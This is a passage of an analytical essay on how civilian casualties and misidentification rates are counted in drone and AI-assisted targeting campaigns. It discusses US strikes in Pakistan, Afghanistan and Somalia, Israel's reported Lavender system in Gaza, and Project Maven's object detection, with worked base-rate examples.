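The chance of proof was bound to be low in Pakistan's tribal areas. The government kept outside journalists away, and families buried the dead quickly. The CIA didn't acknowledge its strikes, so families had nowhere to send their evidence. It is also hard to prove that a man was not a militant when the agency won't reveal why it thought he was one.

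Under this formula, the reported error rate is an unreliable measure of progress. It stays the same if a campaign makes half as many mistakes but identifies twice the share of them, and it falls to zero if the campaign stops investigating.

### Which strikes anybody checks

Statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*. In medicine, it arises when doctors biopsy only patients with a suspicious scan, so cancers the scan missed don't appear in the statistics. In a bombing campaign, investigators usually look at a strike only if somebody complains.

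Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes, and 20 of them kill civilians. Ten of the strikes are alleged to have killed civilians, and eight of those allegations are true. Investigators examine those ten strikes and judge all ten correctly, so they find that civilians died in 80% of the strikes they checked. If the force then assumes that the other 90 strikes killed no civilians, it will report a rate of 8%. Neither figure is close to the true rate of 20%.

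A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how much the reported result of a strike can depend on who examines it. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. A drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because intelligence suggested that the local branch of the Islamic State would use such a car in another attack. Analysts took the driver's stops and the containers he loaded as signs of a bomb. The crew destroyed the car in the courtyard of a family home. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike" and said that at least one of the dead was an Islamic State facilitator.

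The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. The New York Times obtained security camera footage from his office that showed him and his colleagues filling containers with water. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and no militants. An Air Force review later blamed confirmation bias, among other failures, but found no violation of the law.

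Correcting the record took 19 days and depended on unusual circumstances. Kabul was full of journalists, Ahmadi's employer in California could vouch for him, and cameras had recorded much of his day. Without these circumstances, he would probably have been recorded in the statistics as the facilitator Milley had described. The children might still have been counted as civilians, but as bystanders near a correctly chosen target.

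### "Credible" and "not credible"

US military commands sort allegations of civilian harm into "credible" and "not credible". A command classes an allegation as credible if it concludes that US forces more likely than not harmed civilians. The "not credible" category therefore includes both false allegations and allegations that might well be true. Suppose a command receives ten allegations of one death each, and the evidence makes each one 40% likely. It should expect about four to be true, but it will report no civilian deaths.

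How often the evidence reaches 50% depends on how thoroughly investigators look for it. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School examined 228 investigations that the US military conducted in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

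Two New York Times projects tested the results against evidence from the ground. For the first, published in 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five strikes by the US-led coalition had killed a civilian, a rate 31 times as high as the one in 157 implied by the coalition's own figures. They avoided much of the verification bias by choosing areas and then checking the strikes there, whether or not anybody had complained. However, the areas had been under Islamic State control, and the rate may have been different elsewhere.

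In 2021 Khan published an analysis of 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments from Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the allegations credible. Investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. The military attributed 4% of the cases it accepted to mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites Khan visited, such mistakes were a major factor in 17% of the incidents and caused nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Her sites were not a random sample, but one would expect a difference in this direction if misidentified men are the hardest victims to prove innocent.

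Suppose, for example, that a campaign kills 300 civilians. The attackers mistook 250 of them, all men, for militants, and the other 50 were women and children nearby. If investigators prove that 2% of the men and 40% of the women and children were civilians, the record will list five men and 20 women and children. A reader would conclude that the attackers seldom mistook civilians for militants and mainly killed bystanders, even though they had mistaken five-sixths of the victims for militants.

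### Somalia

The one civilian in the CIA's records was a woman, and the first two whose deaths US Africa Command (AFRICOM) admitted in Somalia were a woman and a child. A strike near the town of El Buur killed the woman and child on 1 April 2018. The next day AFRICOM announced that the strike had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child, who had been among the five. *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* (2025) concluded that the strike had more likely than not killed a third civilian, whose death had been "previously unknown to the command". The recorded share of civilians among the dead rose from zero to 40%, and then to 50% or 60%, depending on whether the third civilian was one of the original five. The last correction took seven years and began with information from outside groups.

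The Intercept obtained AFRICOM's internal list of 14 allegations from 2018. AFRICOM had judged two of them credible, both from ground operations, but had disclosed neither. A spokesman still maintained that the strike near El Buur was the only credible case.

One of the allegations that AFRICOM rejected concerned a strike on 2 August 2018, which it had said killed four terrorists. Its internal summary described only two of the four men in the vehicle as armed. According to the summary, "several circumstantial factors" indicated that "the three adult males" were associated with the militant group al-Shabaab, but the document did not specify them. AFRICOM in effect relied on proxy features both to justify the strike and to reject the allegation. The Intercept took the reference to three men to mean that AFRICOM had no evidence against the fourth, though it could mean the three men other than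 the intended target. Amnesty International interviewed seven people and concluded that three of the dead were civilians, a businessman and two well-diggers.

AFRICOM assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. Its spokesman said that investigators couldn't reach areas under al-Shabaab's control and had other ways to assess the claims. Many of the sites were indeed out of investigators' reach, but Amnesty interviewed roughly 150 people about US strikes, none of whom had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about the strikes.

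Airwars, a British group that collects reports of civilian harm from air campaigns, had a much higher count. By late 2025, its *US Forces in Somalia* listed 91 to 167 civilian deaths that US forces had confirmed or at least two credible sources had reported. It listed five as confirmed by the United States. It also listed between 3,192 and 4,877 militants reportedly killed, which would make civilians about 2% to 5% of the dead. But the attacker's announcement is often the only source for the number of militants killed, so the militant count may include men like the well-diggers.

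### The Jamaame strikes

On 15 November 2025, explosions destroyed homes and a Quranic school in Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia. Witnesses counted at least 15 explosions. The Guardian (2026) concluded from photographs, video, X-rays of shrapnel wounds and witness testimony that a US attack had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. One family lost a pregnant mother and her four sons, aged four to ten.

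AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strikes Targeting al-Shabaab* (2025) confirmed airstrikes on 14 and 15 November about 55 kilometres north-east of the port of Kismayo, close to Jamaame, but gave no casualty figures. AFRICOM later assessed reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths and found that they did not meet the "more likely than not" standard. *The human cost of surging US air strikes in Somalia* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, reports that Al Jazeera asked whether investigators had spoken to survivors, relatives or hospital staff, and AFRICOM did not say. The article also points out that the finding does not establish that US strikes caused no harm.

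The dispute is about who killed the children, since nobody has seriously suggested that they were fighters. Somali troops and a US-trained commando unit were attacking al-Shabaab in the area at the same time. A man who lost his wife and baby daughter told Drop Site News (2025) that he had seen mortar fire from across the river and about six bombs from the sky. Other witnesses told the Guardian that missiles had caused the deaths, and one said there was "no way" the explosions were mortars. Airwars lists at least 21 people killed and notes that its sources disagree about who was responsible.

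The Guardian's evidence makes US responsibility for at least some of the deaths likely. AFRICOM has published nothing to rebut it and has released no drone video, which might settle the question. It is also unknown whether the attackers mistook the homes for al-Shabaab positions or were aiming at somebody nearby. Casualty counts combine deaths from misidentification with deaths of bystanders, so even a perfect count of civilian deaths would not by itself measure how often a classifier picks the wrong person.

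AFRICOM released its own casualty figures until May 2025, when it stopped, a step it described as temporary. Its assessments for the first 14 strikes of that year add up to about 76 combatants and no civilians killed, according to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025). By 3 December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 airstrikes that year, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), but it still wasn't publishing estimates of the dead, so there is no official error rate for these strikes.

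### Official and independent counts

Official and outside counts of civilian deaths differ in every campaign that has both. In July 2016 the Obama administration estimated that its strikes outside war zones had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants between 2009 and 2015. For the same years, Airwars published estimates from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of 256 civilians killed in Pakistan, 124 in Yemen and fewer than ten in Somalia. Together, these are three to six times the official estimate. The administration's figures imply a total of about 2,500 deaths. If that total is right but the Bureau's civilian count is more accurate, about 15% of the dead were civilians, rather than 3% to 5%.

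| Campaign | Civilian deaths, official count | Civilian deaths, outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, about a year to mid-2011 | 1 | At least 45 |
| Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | About 380–390, without Libya |
| Iraq and Syria, against the Islamic State | 1,417 | At least 8,300 |
| Somalia, 2007 to late 2025 | 5 | 91–167 |

Airwars's count for Iraq and Syria is about six times the official one, compared with 18 to 33 times for outside counts in Somalia. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that the coalition in Iraq and Syria accepted more outside evidence. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said pressure from his group and others led the coalition to admit more than 1,300 deaths. The coalition may also have had better information about what it hit, or outsiders' information from Somalia may be worse.

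Attribution is one of the most serious weaknesses of outside counts. Turkey has also carried out drone strikes in Somalia, apparently including one in March 2024 that reportedly killed more than 20 people. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) examined Airwars' figure of 47 US strikes in 2023, when AFRICOM reported 18. In 13 of the entries, no source directly blamed the United States. Airwars had inferred US involvement from the Somali government's references to "international partners". Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, replied that the group casts a wide net so that it can ask AFRICOM about every possible case. This is a sensible way to find leads, but it makes the resulting total unreliable. New America also noted that the United States has previously passed off its own strikes as those of other countries, so US denials don't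 always settle who carried out a strike.

Death tolls for the same events can differ widely depending on the rules for which deaths to include. New America counted 6 to 31 civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia during Donald Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Airwars listed a minimum of 134 to 174 alleged deaths, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*. The second figure includes allegations that Airwars itself considers weak or contested.

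Many of the sources also take sides. Al-Shabaab's news agency circulated some of the first photographs from Jamaame, and other local sources blamed a regional leader or clan militias. The Guardian's witnesses said that al-Shabaab had never entered the town, while Drop Site News said the group had controlled it for decades. People who live under an armed group, or who fear another attack, have reason to deny that fighters were present. Governments aren't consistent either. By 2013 the Pakistani government had given three different totals for civilians killed by US drones (400, 147 and 67), according to Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013).

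Names also complicate the count. A baby who died at Jamaame appears in one account as Nurto, aged seven months, and in another as Layla, aged ten months. Airwars recognised that these were the same child, but it warns that two of its other entries may describe the same man's family. If they do, its total of 21 counts some people twice.

Outsiders have the most trouble establishing whether a dead man was a fighter. His neighbours may not know, or may not say, and AFRICOM points out that it has classified intelligence that monitors can't see. Mistaking fighters for civilians can inflate a count of civilian deaths, just as false positives swamped SKYNET's list. Suppose 1,000 people die, 50 of them civilians. A monitoring group learns of 40 of the 50, but also mistakes 10% of the 950 fighters for civilians. It will report 135 civilian deaths, nearly three times the true number. If 300 of the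 1,000 were civilians, the group would report 310 with the same error rates.

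## What happens when software scores a whole population?

The NSA scored 55 million phones with SKYNET, but nobody has shown that a high score led to a strike. Six Israeli intelligence officers say that their army used similar software, called Lavender, to choose people to kill in Gaza. They spoke anonymously for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call.

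On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Until then, the officers said, the Israeli army had bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and analysts built a case against each one. After the attack, the army declared as targets all members of the military wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The target list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, most of them junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

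### How Lavender reportedly worked

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The software learned the traits of known militants and looked for the same traits in everyone else, which makes each rating a composite proxy in Wolf's sense. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, says a "target machine" of this kind could use traits such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post added a stronger trait, being named in Hamas's own files.

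According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the army probably used *positive-unlabelled learning*. Ordinary training uses confirmed examples of both classes, but the army had confirmed militants and a large group of unlabelled people, mostly civilians but including some militants it had not found. To turn a person's resemblance to known militants into a probability of being one, the designers have to make an assumption about how many militants are in the unlabelled group.

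Suppose 1,000 residents share a pattern of calls and travel, and the army already knows that 100 of them are militants. If the army knows one in five militants of every kind, the group contains about 500 militants, and each person in it has a 50% chance of being one. But if the pattern is typical of commanders, the army may already know half of the militants who show it. The group then contains only 200 militants, and the chance is 20%. The software cannot distinguish these cases because the data are identical. Israel's known militants were probably not a representative sample of all militants, given how little it knew about the junior ones.

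Officers set the threshold for flagging people, and the number Lavender flagged changed constantly, reaching 37,000 at its peak. "In a day without targets", a senior officer called B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence, because a check of several hundred flagged people had found it 90% accurate. B. said he then spent about 20 seconds on each person to make sure the target was a man, since the military wings have no women. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, where the army bombed them, usually at night.

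The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended around the time the army approved the list. Another said everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many people the army bombed mainly because of a rating.

### What the military denies

In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. A longer IDF statement (2024), updated in October 2026, repeats this and adds that an analyst must examine each target independently, an intelligence officer must approve it, and nobody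 may identify a target from the database alone.

The first denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200. He described software "for finding new terrorists", first used in 2021, that scored people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that humans made the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the software was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. Three people also told The Washington Post that Lavender scores people. But Ynet's summary of a New York Times investigation calls Lavender a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses. Both descriptions could be right, because a database can include a score for each person.

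The rest of the IDF's denial describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. The rule against relying on Lavender alone also does not specify how strong the additional evidence must be, so a suspect's sex formally counts as additional evidence.

The Washington Post's sources described less uniform practice than +972's. They said analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week. A five-hour review of each of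 37,000 people would have taken the roughly 300 soldiers in the targeting centre about seven weeks of 12-hour days, so most people on a list that long cannot have received one early in the war.

Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one newsroom. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) describes a film with testimony from 24 military and intelligence personnel. The film adds witnesses, but one of its two directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the +972 article. Human Rights Watch confirmed separately that the army has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does. The figures of 37,000 people and 90% accuracy come from officers who spoke to +972, and the military has confirmed neither.

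### What could "10% error" mean?

If Lavender was 90% accurate, the number of people it got wrong depends on which group the 10% error rate applies to. Israeli intelligence later listed 47,653 active fighters in Gaza, which leaves about 2.25 million other residents. A false positive rate of 10% would have put 225,000 of them on the list, six times the size of the whole list. Even if the software had scored only adult men, roughly a quarter of the population, it would have wrongly flagged more than 50,000.

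The other reading, that 10% of the people Lavender flagged were flagged wrongly, fits both the arithmetic and +972's description of the check, in which reviewers sampled people Lavender had already selected. Precision was therefore 90%, and a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

In that case the false positive rate was about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% that the NSA first reported for SKYNET. By the precision formula, almost all of SKYNET's flags at that rate would have been wrong, while most of Lavender's would have been right, because the base rates were so different. About one resident of Gaza in 48 was a fighter, while perhaps one Pakistani phone in 55,000 belonged to a courier. A precision of 90% is therefore believable in principle, but it is much less certain that the army measured it properly.

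To support the 90% accuracy figure, the reviewers would have had to draw a random sample of flagged people and use evidence that Lavender had not used to establish whether each was a current member of a military wing. If they found 30 errors among 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,200 people on the full list. They would also have had to record the cases they could not decide. If they confirmed 230 of the 300, rejected 25 and could not decide on 45, leaving out the undecided cases would give an accuracy of 90%, even though only 77% of the sample were confirmed as militants.

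Measuring a false positive rate requires a sample of known civilians, whether or not the software flagged them. If the true rate was 0.16%, a sample of 300 civilians would most likely include nobody on the list, and the army would have needed tens of thousands to measure the rate well. A sample of flagged people cannot reveal the miss rate either. If 33,300 of the 37,000 people flagged were fighters and Gaza had 47,653 fighters, Lavender missed about 30% of them, but the two lists may not define a fighter in the same way.

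The officers' check of each target's sex could also have served as a crude test of the list's accuracy, because any woman on the list was an error. If officers rejected 1,000 women, the list probably also contained at least 1,000 wrongly flagged men, since civilians who resemble militants are more likely to be male. Nobody has published the number of women rejected.

### Looser definitions and lower thresholds

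The reviewers reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so police officers and rescue workers had ties to it without being fighters. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The software would then have learned to flag people who communicate like civil servants, and a reviewer who used the same loose definition would have marked those matches as correct.

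For example, a sample of 300 might contain 210 fighters, 60 civilian employees of the Hamas government and 30 people with no link to Hamas. Its accuracy would be 90% if measured by affiliation but 70% if measured by membership of a military wing. At 70%, a list of 37,000 would include 11,100 people who were not fighters. B. said that when officers defined an operative more broadly, the machine began producing "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

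The check's result also applies only to the threshold in use when the reviewers drew the sample, and the officers did not say what that was. If the list then had 20,000 names, about 2,000 would have been wrong. If a lower threshold later added 17,000 lower-scoring people, only 60% of them militants, it would have added 6,800 errors. Precision on the full list would have fallen to 76%, but officers would still have relied on the test result of 90%.

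| What the 10% measures | Wrongly flagged people |
|---|---|
| Share of all civilians whom Lavender flagged | About 225,000, which is impossible on a list of 37,000 |
| Share of the 37,000 flagged people | 3,700 |
| Share of a shorter list, before the threshold fell (invented example) | 8,800 |
| Share of flagged people with no tie to Hamas, when another 20% are its civilian employees (invented example) | 11,100 |

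B. said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. In Wolf's terms, this is a failure of identification. Even a perfect list would not have prevented it, and checking the names on the list would not detect it. Officers also told +972 that the army sometimes struck a house when the target was not there. The share of strikes that killed a fighter could therefore be well below the precision of the list.

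B. still defended the method, saying he trusted statistics far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. He may be right that angry analysts would have made more mistakes per target, since nobody has published an error rate for analysts who did the same work by hand. But they could not have produced 37,000 targets. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 50 includes five innocent people and a list of 37,000 includes 3,700.

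### How many of Gaza's dead were fighters?

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. The 47,653 names come from this database, and the army reportedly took them from the armed groups' own documents. As of May 2025, the database listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in total. Analysts had attached a specific piece of intelligence to each certain death.

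The reporters compared these figures with the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by then. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians. If all 8,900 fighters were among the 53,000, they made up 17% of the dead, and the reporters counted the other 83% as civilians. Counting only the fighters whose deaths were certain raises the civilian share to 86%.

This calculation counts all the dead as civilians unless Israel had identified them as fighters, so its bias is the opposite of the EKIA rule's in Afghanistan. The reporters' intelligence sources said that the database left out fighters whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. The ministry's count may also omit many deaths, possibly tens of thousands. Including them would raise the civilian share if most were civilians, though some may be fighters.

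Israeli officials had publicly claimed many more dead militants. If the 20,000 that the outgoing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, gave in January 2025 was right, at most 62% of the 53,000 were civilians. But the official totals are unreliable on their face, because a count of the dead cannot fall:

| Date | Militants killed, according to Israeli officials |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Over 10,000 |
| December 2023 | 7,860 |
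| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later |
| August 2024 | 17,000 |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" |
| January 2025 | 20,000 |

A security source said the early totals relied on commanders who reported, in effect, "I killed five terrorists." A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," said an intelligence source who had accompanied troops. The database is better evidence than those totals because its compilers had to match each death to a name.

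The army confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, it called them "incorrect" without giving other figures.

Later figures have not settled the question. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports an even higher civilian share, about 94%, for the offensive that began in March 2025, based on data from the conflict monitor ACLED. According to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), the Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. It adds that Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000 that January, and that the army's deputy chief of staff called all the dead "terrorists". That description is inconsistent with the army's own list, because even if Israel had killed everyone on it and the 15,000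 people whom US intelligence thinks Hamas recruited during the war, more than 7,000 of the dead would belong to neither group.

### Why the death toll does not measure Lavender

The 83% civilian share does not measure Lavender's error rate, because the toll includes people killed by ground troops, by shelling and in strikes on buildings. A separate system called the Gospel helped to select those buildings. The 3,700 in the earlier calculation is the number of people wrongly flagged, whether or not they were killed. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed 8,900 named fighters by any means, so most of the militants on a list of 37,000 must have survived.

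The army also knowingly accepted civilian deaths. Two of the officers +972 interviewed said that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilians to die for each junior militant. B. remembered the limit falling to five for a time, which made attacks difficult "because if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the New York Times's finding that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. According to Country News, the newspaper also found that the military removed a daily limit on the number of civilians at risk and tightened the rules from November 2023. The IDF says it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually and sets no fixed limits by category.

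A simple model separates the two causes of civilian deaths. Let *p* be the share of strikes aimed at a real fighter, and *c* the average number of bystanders killed in each strike. If every strike kills the person it was aimed at, and all the bystanders are civilians, each strike kills 1 + *c* people, of whom *p* on average are fighters:

civilian share of the dead = 1 − *p* / (1 + *c*)

| Strikes aimed at a real fighter | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian share of the dead |
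|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 83% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 83% |

An army with a flawless list could produce the same total as one that picked the wrong man half the time but killed fewer people around him. Calculating *p* from the total therefore requires knowing *c* for the strikes that relied on Lavender. The limits on permitted deaths do not establish *c*, because a strike may kill more or fewer people than the rules allow.

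Misidentification and accepted bystander deaths also multiply each other. If the army carries out 100 strikes with a precision of 90%, and each strike kills five bystanders as well as its target, it kills 90 fighters and 510 civilians. Ten of those civilians are men the army mistook for fighters, and another 50 are bystanders who died beside them, so removing the ten mistaken targets from the list would have saved 60 lives. The army accepted those 50 bystander deaths in exchange for killing militants, but there were no militants in those ten houses.

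## Do systems that recognise objects and sites avoid the problem?

Lavender had to infer whether a person belonged to an armed group, which no sensor records. Recognising objects in images is easier, because a tank looks much the same whoever is inside it. Armies use object-recognition software to search drone video and satellite images for vehicles, weapons and buildings. This software avoids much of the proxy problem when the object is a tank, because tanks are built for military use. But most objects in a war zone are things like trucks and houses, and identifying one correctly does not establish whether it is lawful to attack.

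### From an image to a label

Most of these systems use a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from examples. People first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box "truck", "tank" or "person". Training adjusts the program until its boxes and labels match theirs as closely as possible. When the program receives a new image, it picks out edges and textures, combines them into larger shapes, and proposes boxes that may contain an object. It then gives each box a score, usually between 0 and 1, for every possible label. The box gets the label with the highest score, and the operator sees only the boxes whose score passes a threshold.

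The program can choose only from its list of classes, so if the list has no class for ambulances, it will probably label an ambulance as a van or a truck. At best, a confidence score of 0.9 for "truck" means that nine in ten boxes with that score contain a truck, and the share may be much lower on terrain unlike the training images. The score does not reflect who owns the truck or what it is carrying.

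Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack based on technology that armies already use. A drone's camera shows trucks arriving at a disused community centre, where four people load them. The software labels the cargo as large boxes or crates and the people as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. An analyst concludes that the boxes hold weapons and recommends a strike. That conclusion could be wrong even if every label is correct, because the software cannot detect what is inside the crates.

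Correctly recognising an object may not be enough to establish that it is a lawful target. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, through what it is, where it is, or how the enemy uses it or plans to use it, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A tank normally qualifies because of what it is, so detecting a tank comes close to detecting the feature that determines its legal status. A truck or a school can qualify only because of where it is or how the enemy uses it. A camera sometimes shows that use, for instance when someone fires a rocket from a schoolyard, but it usually shows only the vehicle or building.

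Better object recognition does little to solve this problem. Suppose a detector's truck labels are right 98% of the time, and one truck in 50 on a certain road carries fighters. Of every 100 objects it labels as trucks, 98 are trucks, and on average 1.96 of those carry fighters. A perfect detector would raise that average only to 2.

### How false alarms pile up

A detector that searches a large area has the same base-rate problem as SKYNET, even when the object it looks for is military by design. Suppose an army is looking for ten mobile rocket launchers in 1,000 square kilometres. Its software divides a satellite image into 100,000 squares, each 100 metres on a side. The software finds nine of the ten launchers and wrongly reports a launcher in one of every 1,000 empty squares. The army gets nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of about 8%.

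The army takes a new image every day. If the false alarms are random, caused by shadows or blur, they fall on a different 100 squares each day, and after 30 days the software will have flagged nearly 3,000 empty squares at least once. If an analyst added every alert to a list of suspected sites, almost every entry would be wrong.

Random errors are easy to remove. If the software reports a launcher only when it detects one in the same square two days running, chance will produce a false alarm about once in ten days. The software will still find eight of the ten launchers, provided they stay where they are. But some false alarms come from things that look like a launcher every day, such as a lorry loaded with drainpipes in a builder's yard. If all 100 false alarms are of this kind, the rule removes none of them, but it does remove any launcher whose crew moved it overnight.

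Video gives a detector many more chances to err. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, so a detector that raises a false alarm in one frame in 100,000 will raise about one an hour for every drone in the air. Engineers therefore need to know how many false alarms a detector raises per hour or per square kilometre, which a percentage measured on test pictures doesn't show.

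### What Maven's accuracy figures measured

The best-known military detector came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* reports that the first generation of models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

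These figures describe versions of the software that are at least two years old. The field has moved very fast, so the figures are a poor guide to what Maven could do in 2026.

These figures were also incomplete when they were new. The 60% figure most naturally means that Maven correctly labelled 60 of every 100 real objects. That implies it missed or mislabelled the other 40, but doesn't show how often it mistook a shed or a shadow for an object it was meant to find. A detector with this score might raise five false alarms for every 100 real objects, or 5,000.

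The result of such a test also depends on whether anyone has tried to hide the objects. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because "they are all still camouflaged". A detector tested on vehicles parked in the open would score much higher.

Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful, because it can search footage that no analyst has time to watch and find some things that people miss.

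### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Maven's role in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that The Intercept published with Airwars, links Maven's role to the men in the vehicle.

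One of them, a 35-year-old father of five named Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that two friends were driving him home from their work at an olive press. Helicopters fired on them about 300 metres from the raid, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

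Maven correctly reported a vehicle, so a test that compared its boxes with the vehicles on the ground would have recorded a true positive. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake came afterwards, when somebody decided that the vehicle was hostile. Shabibi does not describe the commander's reasons, but the commander may have taken the vehicle's closeness to the raid as evidence that it was part of the fight, the same mistake that the ground team in Uruzgan made.

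Maven's better detection made the outcome worse. If the software had missed the vehicle too, the three men would probably have got home. In general, the number of civilian vehicles an army attacks is the number it notices multiplied by the chance that somebody misjudges one. A detector that doubles the number noticed also doubles the number attacked, unless the people who use it become better at judging what they see.

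### Somalia before and after Maven

If finding more objects leads to more mistakes, civilian harm should rise where an army introduces a detector. Shabibi looked for such a rise in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the article on Airwars' site, cites Manson's reporting that Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Maven's models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the terrain at least was familiar. The article compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date and the two years after. The table gives the figures as Bot Mutiny relays them, along with deaths per strike and changes calculated from those figures.

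| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the rate is also statistically weak. Roughly 9 of 64 strikes were harmful in the earlier period, compared with a little over 30 of 153 in the later one. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would still appear about one time in four. Airwars' counts for Somalia are also disputed.

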